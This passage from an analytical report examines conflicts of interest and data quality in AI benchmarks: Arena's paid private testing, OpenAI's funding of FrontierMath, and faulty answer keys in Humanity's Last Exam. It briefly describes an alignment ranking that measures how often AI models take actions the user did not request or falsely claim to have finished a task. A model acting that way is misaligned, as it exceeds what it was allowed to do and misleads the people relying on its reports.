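Some of the changes should help. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses what went wrong with Llama 4 Maverick.

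But the company now promises to release less of its voting data than it once did. In mid-2025 LMArena said in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that from 1 July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. By April 2026 Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction of the data", and the October version says the same. Both versions say that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the published data. Outsiders can use that data to check the calculations, but they can't tell whether the missing votes would change the result.

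The current policy also requires every contest to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of contests to be between two public models. Up to 80% could therefore include an unreleased model. Arena does not say how close it comes to that limit, but visitors may spend much of their time helping companies develop products.

### Can a company rank its own customers?

Arena justifies selling evaluations by arguing that businesses spend millions on AI models and need an independent way to compare them. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) describes how the company presents itself as neutral and separate from the developers it evaluates. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences. If people stopped trusting the ranking, a high place on it would be worth less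 to developers, and Arena might lose visitors too.

This argument is stronger for the private evaluations than for the public ranking. A developer choosing between 20 versions wants accurate results, because a flattering score for the wrong version would lead it to release an inferior product. Once it has chosen, it wants the highest possible public score. Concern for its reputation gives Arena a good reason not to falsify votes, since being found out could ruin the company. That concern is less of a safeguard against small decisions that favour large customers, such as how often to show a model, when to retire it, or how many versions a developer may test.

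Arena did not sell evaluations until September 2025, so those sales can't explain the advantages that Singh and colleagues found. Meta, which had the most private tests, is also not among the four customers that The Information names. A likelier explanation is that the site needed the newest models to attract visitors, and large developers had the most models to offer. A university leaderboard can depend on developers in this way without charging them. But the private testing that Singh and colleagues wanted to restrict now resembles the product that Arena sells, so tighter limits might reduce its revenue.

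OpenAI paid for the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so Arena is not the only benchmark maker to take money from a developer it ranks. Arena's fees reportedly depend on how much a customer tests, and there is no sign that they depend on how well the customer's models score. This is better than charging by score, but it still gives Arena a reason to please the customers who test the most.

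Arena also has more room for judgement as it moves beyond simple votes. In October 2026 it introduced an alignment ranking, which measures how often models take actions the user did not request, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena has to decide what counts as an unrequested action, whereas voters decide which answer wins in its original ranking. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). These results are very weak evidence that Arena favours OpenAI, a reported customer, because OpenAI's models may simply behave better on these measures.

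### What would show favouritism

The most direct way to check whether payment affects scores would be to enter the same model twice, once through a paying customer and once through a developer that pays nothing. Singh and colleagues' test with identical copies shows that this is practical, but it would need many votes. With 3,000 votes for each copy, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a bias of less than about 18 points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 30,000 votes each, a bias of about 6 points would be detectable.

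Researchers could also check whether developers' scores rise after they become customers. A rise would not by itself prove favouritism, because customers receive data that may help them build models that voters like. Researchers would have to test the same models with a separate group of voters. If customers' models did equally well there, the models would have really improved, at least by the standard of public taste. If the advantage appeared only on Arena, the cause would more likely be how Arena chooses contests or handles votes.

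Researchers could also compare customers' models with others of similar age and quality, looking at how often Arena shows them, how soon it retires them and how many private tests it allows. They would need a list of customers with dates, a complete record of contests and a register of private tests, including those that developers withdrew. Arena could publish most of this without revealing what users asked.

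In 2026 Arena began offering academics up to $50,000 per project for research on evaluation, and some projects may also get access to its data. The maximum grant is more than HAL's first round cost, and Arena welcomes work that examines existing methods. But Arena chooses the projects and sets the conditions for using the data, so researchers who want to investigate Arena itself would need its permission to see that data.

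## FrontierMath: a non-profit's benchmark paid for by OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI, a non-profit, announced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems secret. OpenAI had paid for the work, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. The public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Six weeks after Epoch AI's announcement, OpenAI reported a record score on the test.

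### How Epoch AI made the problems

The original benchmark had 300 problems in three tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes them as ranging in difficulty from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. A fourth tier followed in July 2025, with 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects.

Marking a proof takes an expert, so FrontierMath requires a definite answer instead. The model can reason at length and run code, and then submits a short Python program that returns its answer, often a whole number. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the program has to finish within 30 seconds, and the model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. This makes marking easier, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that it limits the test to problems whose answer is a number or another object that is easy to write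 down, such as a matrix. A model can also get the right answer without being able to prove that it is correct.

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. A commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* found Epoch AI job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, plus $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. The commenter estimated a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. With 300 problems and the commenter's other assumptions, the total would be roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. A five-year CAREER award, at about $600,000, falls in the middle of that range.

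Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online editors. A leak could have led to contamination, wasting the money Epoch AI had paid for the problem. The precautions also gave contributors an idea of who would see their work. The Decoder reported that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use it.

### How the funding came out

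The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the group then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to test any company's models and publish the results, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved and its written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

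Epoch AI asked for the second permission before its November announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its new reasoning model, o3. OpenAI said o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

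In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that contributors had not heard about the funding even after 20 December. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said there was a "verbal agreement" not to train models on them.

Besiroglu wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money, but Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had told only some of them. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that only those who explicitly asked had found out.

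Besiroglu also referred to a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, then said that Epoch AI was still developing this set. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". OpenAI replied that it had not trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide the development of o1 or o3, according to a quotation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called bruce. It said it had downloaded the problems long after finalizing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version.

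### Could OpenAI have trained on the answers?

Epoch AI has since finished the held-out set, so it can compare an OpenAI model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and problems whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Part of the benchmark | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
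| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

In Tiers 1–3 the model scored higher on the problems OpenAI has, as it would if OpenAI had cheated. But the gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be anything from nothing to 25 points. In Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had not received. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for the older GPT-5 Pro, which solved five of the 20 held-out problems and three of the other 28. There are too few problems for any of these comparisons to be conclusive. The low scores on the problems OpenAI does have are better evidence against cheating, because a model that had memorised the solutions would have solved nearly all of them.

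The comparison can't clear o3, because o3 is an older model. OpenAI has the questions for the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison also can't rule out that the company worked out its own solutions to them.

### Could it have used the score to choose its methods?

A developer can benefit from a test without training on it. It can train several small models by different methods, run each on FrontierMath, and keep the method whose model scores best. Several commenters on the contractor's post were more worried about this than about training on the test. OpenAI could repeat the test as often as it liked, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch AI to score a finished model.

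The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. OpenAI's denial covers more than training, but only for o1 and o3, not later models. No outside evidence settles whether the denial is true. Testing models on the held-out problems would not help much, because a method that improves a model at this kind of mathematics should raise its score on both groups of problems.

Such a score would reflect real ability, so it would not mislead the public about the model. The harm would be to competitors, who lacked the same tool, and to contributors, some of whom may have joined to help warn the world about dangerous AI and would not have wanted to speed up its development.

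### The damage to trust

The loss of trust is much easier to document, and it did not depend on OpenAI misusing the problems. People doubted OpenAI's scores on the benchmark more than any other developer's. Sevilla conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, still described the o3 result as "somewhat controversial" because OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

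Promises made afterwards were of limited use. When one commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing, a contributor to the benchmark replied that this would not be very reassuring, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept its word and people often train on data without noticing.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. In Epoch AI's own test, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. There are innocent explanations for the gap, though it looked suspicious after the dispute over funding.

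At the announcement, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let o3 reason for a long time. Glazer later confirmed, in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that OpenAI had used far longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually sold also used less computing power than the one it tested in December. OpenAI may also have had a better scaffold.

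The two tests also used different problems. OpenAI used 180 from an early version, while Epoch AI used 290 from a later one. This probably accounts for only part of the gap. OpenAI's 25% is about 45 problems. If the later set had included all 180 earlier problems, and o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the new ones, it would still have scored nearly 16%.

The low score is weak evidence against memorisation, since a model should not need hours of extra computing to reproduce an answer it has memorised. But customers could have got the wrong impression in December, because the model they could buy four months later was much worse at these problems than the one advertised. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena drew the same complaint that April.

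### New terms and old funders

Epoch AI promised in 2025 to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work. It also undertook to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to offer AI companies equal access, whether by publishing the tests or by charging every company for them. The terms of its mathematics benchmarks have changed accordingly:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Open Problems (2026) |
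|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | OpenAI | OpenAI | Schmidt Sciences, sales of access |
| Private problems OpenAI can see | All 290 | 28 of 48 | None are private |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 | None exist at the start |
| Terms for other developers | No access | No access | Same as for OpenAI |

The figures for the first four tiers are from before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. OpenAI had also commissioned Tier 4, which was already in preparation when Epoch AI made its promises. Tier 4's terms are stricter than the original ones because OpenAI doesn't receive the held-out questions. But testing a commercial model still means sending its developer the questions, as it did for HELM.

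Epoch AI says on its *Funders* page that most of its money comes from grants and donations, rather than from commercial clients such as OpenAI. The page lists about $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026, but doesn't give amounts for commercial contracts. Epoch AI's other clients include Google DeepMind and xAI, and it did a small pilot for Anthropic. It says that before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.

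Relying on one foundation for so much of its funding is risky for Epoch AI, but Coefficient Giving has no model in the ranking. A less obvious conflict is that Epoch AI invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, because it expects them to gain value in the situations where its work matters most. It discloses these investments, and one benchmark result is unlikely to move a diversified portfolio much. Staff also have commercial opportunities. Besiroglu and three colleagues left in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work.

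### Errors in two problems out of five

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After human checks, it released a second version on 12 June. It had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

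This is a bad result for a benchmark that paid experts to write and vet its questions. The comparable figures given earlier were about 6.5% for MMLU and at least 16% for SWE-bench Verified. The problems are far harder to check than school-level questions, and secrecy made checking harder still because only Epoch AI, its contributors and OpenAI could see the answers.

Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the audit. As with SWE-bench, OpenAI had an interest in removing errors that lowered its own scores. The corrections help its competitors just as much, and Epoch AI published the number of problems it changed. The arrangement gave FrontierMath a sponsor willing to pay for corrections 18 months after release, which most university benchmarks lack.

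The faulty problems are also a better test for cheating than the held-out set. A model trained on the old answer key would sometimes give the key's wrong answers, which it would be very unlikely to reach on its own. Epoch AI could check its old records of OpenAI's models for these answers and compare them with its records of Google's or Anthropic's models, whose developers never had the key.

### From 2% to saturation

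Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best FrontierMath score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd doesn't specify the tiers, but the figures are almost certainly for Tiers 1–3, because Epoch AI gives 40.7% for the end of 2025 and GPT-5 Pro scored only 13% on Tier 4 that autumn.

The corrections make the rise look somewhat steeper than it was. If a third of the old problems had wrong answers in the key, a model could not have scored much more than 67% by solving problems correctly, and the 50% that GPT-5.4 Pro got on the old version would have been about 75% of the sound problems. The publication list in Epoch AI's *AI in math* includes its October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the time. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that apparent limit.

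Tier 4 did not stay difficult for AI much longer. Epoch AI had suggested that AI might fail to solve some of the tier's problems for decades. In spring 2026, Google's *AI co-mathematician* solved 23 of the 48 private problems (48%). According to the paper *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves and Google's developers never saw them. The system had no limit on computing, so its score is not directly comparable with most others.

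The Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem by 12 September, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This means that some AI has solved each problem at least once, though no single model necessarily gets all of them right. Saturation took a little over 14 months.

### Tests with no answer key

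Epoch AI's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids the question of who holds the answers by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI released a pilot in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems in July. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems and a three-person editorial board decides whether they are important enough. A program, called a verifier, must be able to check any proposed solution.

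One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Finding one by trial and error is hopeless, but a computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

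Contamination is hardly possible with such problems until someone publishes a solution, and solved problems leave the benchmark. But the method favours problems that ask for a specific object, and Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could confirm. The benchmark also doesn't produce a percentage for each model, so it is less useful for ranking them. Epoch AI also has to decide how much credit the AI deserves when people helped, and in September it added a "human + AI" category because the old rules did not cover such cases.

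Epoch AI owns this benchmark and sells the verifiers, using the money to pay mathematicians for more problems. A verifier lets a company check its model's attempts as often as it wants. Anyone can buy the verifiers, which is an improvement, but so far only OpenAI has. A buyer could still choose methods by their score, though this is less worrying when competitors can buy the same access and every success is a new piece of mathematics.

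Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another set in September, with 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within a fixed budget, models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Using Lean allows the benchmark to test proofs without a special verifier for each problem.

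### Would the benchmark have existed without OpenAI?

Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath probably would not have existed in the same form or by November 2024. Epoch AI went to OpenAI after approaching several other funders, and Friedman had paid only for a pilot. Epoch AI did have other money, including a $4.1 million general grant from what is now Coefficient Giving in April 2024. If FrontierMath cost between $200,000 and $1.1 million, Epoch AI could perhaps have paid for it by dropping other work. A smaller set of problems would have been cheaper.

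Donors have since paid for this kind of work too. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot of Open Problems. But FrontierMath was already famous by then, which made follow-up work easier to fund. In early 2024, it would have been harder to persuade a foundation to pay for a test on which the best models would score 2%.

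OpenAI could also have bought the problems from a data supplier and kept the results to itself. By working with Epoch AI, it gave the public a test that could be run on anyone's models, scored by an organisation that did not build models. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that this kind of evaluation be based outside the leading AI companies. They name Epoch AI among the groups already doing some of it, and want governments and philanthropists to pay for more.

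Epoch AI needed a sponsor for FrontierMath, but it did not need to keep the sponsor secret, and the secrecy caused most of the damage. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable condition. OpenAI would have had little reason to abandon the project over that condition, since it agreed to disclosure as soon as it had a score to announce. Epoch AI would have found it harder to negotiate over ownership, because OpenAI was paying partly for exclusive access to the problems.

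## Humanity's Last Exam: a non-profit and a data company pay experts for questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 hard questions in more than a hundred academic subjects, from Biblical Hebrew to the anatomy of hummingbirds. Two San Francisco organisations made it: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risks, and Scale AI, the data supplier behind SWE-Bench Pro. They released it in January 2025, about two months after Epoch AI announced FrontierMath. Epoch AI had paid its writers by the problem and kept nearly everything secret. For HLE, the two organisations invited experts everywhere to submit questions, offered prizes for the best ones and published most of what they accepted.

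### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected questions through the autumn of 2024. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a written solution. The answer had to be hard to find on the web. It also had to be either a choice from a list or short and exact, so that a program could mark it.

The submission site first tested each question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if only one model got it right, since that answer might have been a guess.

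Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject then suggested improvements, and the organisers and some of the reviewers approved the final set. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a paper in *Nature*, give the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Questions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | More than 70,000 | |
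| Sent to expert reviewers | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after review | About 6,000 | 46% |
| Public set | 2,500 | 42% |

The makers also keep a private held-out set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one. When the first public version was released, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described it as having 3,000 questions. The makers then removed questions that readers had shown to be faulty and questions that a model could answer with a quick web search. Some replacements came from a backup pool, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

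### What the writers earned

The prize pool was $500,000. Half went to the 50 best questions, at $5,000 each, and half to the next 500, at $500 each. The pool averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, or about $167 for each of the original 3,000.

Hardly any writer earned close to the average, and at least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions won nothing. A question that got past the models had about a 4% chance of a prize and expected winnings of $38. The prizes were a cheap way to buy expert work, since 2,500 questions would have cost $750,000 to $2.5 million at the $300 to $1,000 per problem that Epoch AI advertised. The makers also had the expense of running the models on 70,000 attempts and organising the reviews.

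Question writers were also competing for authorship. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, and nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. A *Nature* paper is probably worth more than $200 to a young academic, even when shared with about a thousand co-authors. Contributors could not have known in 2024 where the paper would appear, but they could expect it to be well cited.

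A university group could offer authorship just as easily, since it costs the organisers nothing. The $500,000 in cash is harder to match, since it is most of a five-year CAREER award. Universities still helped to pay for HLE, because many contributors were professors and researchers whose employers paid their salaries while they wrote questions for a benchmark that a non-profit and a company control.

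### Why the filter collects mistakes

A question can defeat a model because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the answer key is wrong. The filter can't tell these apart. If e is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and f is the share of sound questions that defeat the models, then the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is roughly

e / (e + (1 − e)f).

This assumes that every question with a wrong answer key passes, which is nearly true because a model rarely makes the same mistake as the question's writer.

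Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong answer key. If all of them were among the 13,000 that passed, 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers had a wrong key, more than five times the original rate. The real figure could be higher or lower, partly because many attempts were probably rewordings of the same question.

The problem gets worse as models improve. In this example, the models fail about 16% of sound questions. If better models failed only 5%, the same 3% rate of careless mistakes would account for 38% of the questions that passed. Anyone who repeated the contest with today's models would need much more careful reviewers.

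HLE's reviewers could not catch most of these mistakes. The makers did not expect them to verify each solution in full, and under the rules in an early version of the paper, they could skip doing so if it would take more than five minutes. Many questions were so specialised that a proper check would have taken hours.

The rewards also encouraged people to write questions that models would get wrong. A writer whose question the models answered correctly got neither money nor authorship, but could reword it and try again. Rewording can make a question vaguer instead of harder. The organisers awarded the prizes for quality, which gave writers a reason to take care, but a reviewer with five minutes may not be able to tell an excellent question from a flawed one.

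Google is now running a similar contest, with $50,000 in prizes over three weeks for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It launched the contest alongside a benchmark of 544 simple, everyday questions. The incentive is the same, but the risk is smaller if the submitted tasks are as simple as those questions, because almost anyone could check the answers.

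### FutureHouse's review

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. While testing them on HLE's biology and chemistry questions, its staff found some of the answers puzzling and decided to check them. Experts in both subjects compared the answers and written solutions with published research, and the agents helped look for evidence.

In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% (95% confidence interval) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It blamed the rule that the models had to get each question wrong. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, as described in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

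One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it is unreactive enough to count as noble. Published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out, so a model that relied on them would be marked wrong.

Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. According to FutureHouse and an outside expert, the US pharmacy standard applies that limit to vials, and ampoules should be used immediately. AI research tools often answer one hour too because they find a misleading slide from a pharmacy meeting in California, so a model can earn the point by repeating the slide's mistake.

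FutureHouse had an interest in the outcome, since wrong answer keys lowered its own agents' scores. But it published examples with references, so other specialists can check them. If an answer conflicts with the literature, the question lacks the single undisputed answer that HLE's rules required, even though the answer may be right and the published research out of date.

### The makers' reply

The makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. When they counted every question on which even one expert dissented, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from how disagreement was counted, not from different views of the questions.

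In the *Nature* paper, the makers defend the stricter rule with cases in which one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. This is a good argument for using several reviewers. The makers also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature. This is less reassuring, because if only the contributor has seen the evidence, nobody else can tell a discovery from an error. Finally, they say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that was right in all circumstances. Whether this excuses a question depends on how clearly it asks for the best option.

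The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The author knew the question best but also stood to lose a place on the paper and perhaps a prize.

The estimate is based on 200 questions, so its margin of error is about 5 points either way. If the estimate is right, experts would dispute about 385 of the 2,500 answers. The disputed answers also appear to extend beyond biology and chemistry, which make up only 18% of the questions. The makers note that other well-known benchmarks have similar rates, and the audits described earlier found even more faults in FrontierMath.

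### From 8% to 74%

Disputed answers hardly mattered at first, because the models got almost everything wrong. They matter more now:

| Model | Score | Questions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Full set, in the makers' tests |
| o1 | 8.0% | Full set, in the makers' tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | Full set, in the makers' tests after release |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Full set, in the makers' tests after release |
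| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 2,158 text-only questions, August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools, November 2026 |

The Claude Fable 5 score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Anthropic reported the Claude Fable 5.2 score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The rise in scores makes the models' improvement look larger than it was, because the filter held down the early scores. The makers accepted a question only if several models, including GPT-4o and o1, failed it. Those models still scored above zero, mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. Phan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the low scores were partly by design and warned against reading much into small changes near zero. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year.

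The latest score is also hard to interpret because a model with tools can search the web, and HLE's questions and answers have been public since January 2025. Scores on the private set would help show how much difference this makes, but the tables in the *Nature* paper don't include any.

If 15.4% of the answer keys were wrong and no model matched a wrong key, the highest possible score would be 84.6%, only about 10 points above Claude Fable 5.2's score. At this level, a model could gain a few points on a rival by guessing the wrong answers that question writers had marked as correct.

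Developers kept advertising their HLE scores after the criticism. Baack and colleagues counted more than 60% of 2025's mentions after FutureHouse's review, which appeared slightly past the middle of the period between HLE's release and the end of that year. An even spread would have put about half of the mentions after the review, so the criticism at least did not make HLE less popular. Developers had few alternatives, since models had nearly saturated the older general exams.

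### The repair

After the release, the makers paid readers to report errors. They checked each report themselves and sometimes consulted the question's author. They also planned HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions, which researchers could switch to once models' scores neared the limit imposed by faulty questions.

HLE-Diamond was a bigger revision. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, which the makers cleaned with help from researchers in the relevant fields. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. Developers who switch to HLE-Diamond cannot compare their new scores with results from the earlier version.

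A score of 68% has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 questions, compared with just under 2 points with 2,500. Better answer keys are worth that small loss of precision. The new questions are also public, so outside experts can audit a random sample, as FutureHouse did with the old ones.

### A supplier that tests its customers

Like Arena, Scale AI has a reason not to offend large customers whose models it ranks. Unlike Arena, it also gains from a hard test, because it sells training data written by experts, and developers want that data when every leading model fails a set of expert questions. The contest may also have helped Scale AI find people to write the data.

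A customer could buy thousands of new questions in the same style from Scale AI and train a model on them. Even if no test questions leaked, the model's HLE score would probably rise more than its general knowledge, just as the Cohere researchers' small model gained on Arena-like questions but not on MMLU. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Researchers could look for it by comparing customers' gains on HLE with their gains on similar exams from makers that sell no data.

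In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. This gave a model developer a large stake in one of HLE's two makers. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. Developers reveal what they are working on when they buy training data, and they did not want Meta to find out.

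The deal matters more for HLE's private questions, because their value depends on no developer having access to them. Meta could download the public ones like everyone else. There is no sign that Meta has obtained the private set, and the Center for AI Safety's involvement provides some protection. But rivals have to trust that Meta hasn't seen it, as they had to trust OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath.

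Wang was one of three people who supervised the HLE project. *Nature* accepted the paper in November 2025, five months after the Meta deal, and it still lists Wang at Scale AI. The paper names both organisations as funders but declares no competing interests. Readers of that statement would want to know that Scale AI sells to the companies under test and that Meta has a stake in Scale AI.

### The suppliers' case against academic tests

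Data suppliers argue that they are better at this work than universities. Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* says that academics make tests on "shoestring budgets", know little about how people use chatbots, and lack expertise in data, so the tests' answers are often wrong. The essay cites errors in 36% of HellaSwag, an older test of common sense, and repeats FutureHouse's finding about HLE. It recommends having people judge models' answers directly, as leading developers already do.

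Surge AI competes with Scale AI and sells human evaluations, so its criticism is partly an advertisement. The complaint about budgets is fair, since the Princeton group could not have paid for the checks that OpenAI carried out on SWE-bench. But HLE is a poor example of an academic test, because a data supplier helped design, fund and review it. The wrong answers got in anyway. Data expertise doesn't help much if the rules reward questions that models get wrong and nobody has time to check the answers.

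Surge AI has since made its own benchmark, GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages, with 1,275 criteria for marking the answers. GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond together account for 15% of a model's score in Artificial Analysis's main index. Surge AI published the tasks, which lets Artificial Analysis prepare the documents differently and use another company's model as the judge. Artificial Analysis's results therefore don't depend entirely on Surge AI's choices.

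### Paying for whole projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI also made *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production instead of short-answer questions. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

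Projects like this can't be graded with an answer key, so nobody can win a point by matching a mistaken one. However, they are expensive to collect. Each of the index's 240 projects took the professionals about 29 hours on average and cost about $630, more than three times the prize money per HLE question. People also have to judge the results for every new model. If one judge spent half an hour on each project at $60 an hour, testing a single model would cost $7,200. Testing nine models would cost about $65,000 before paying for the agents, which is more than HAL spent on its whole first round.

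## METR and the ARC Prize Foundation: testing paid for by donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and the ARC Prize Foundation are American non-profits that test AI models with donors' money. METR, based in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can handle. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes visual puzzles that need no specialist knowledge and offers cash prizes for programs that solve them. Unlike Arena, METR takes no payment from the companies whose models it tests, but it needs their cooperation to get access to models before release.

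### Measuring a model in hours

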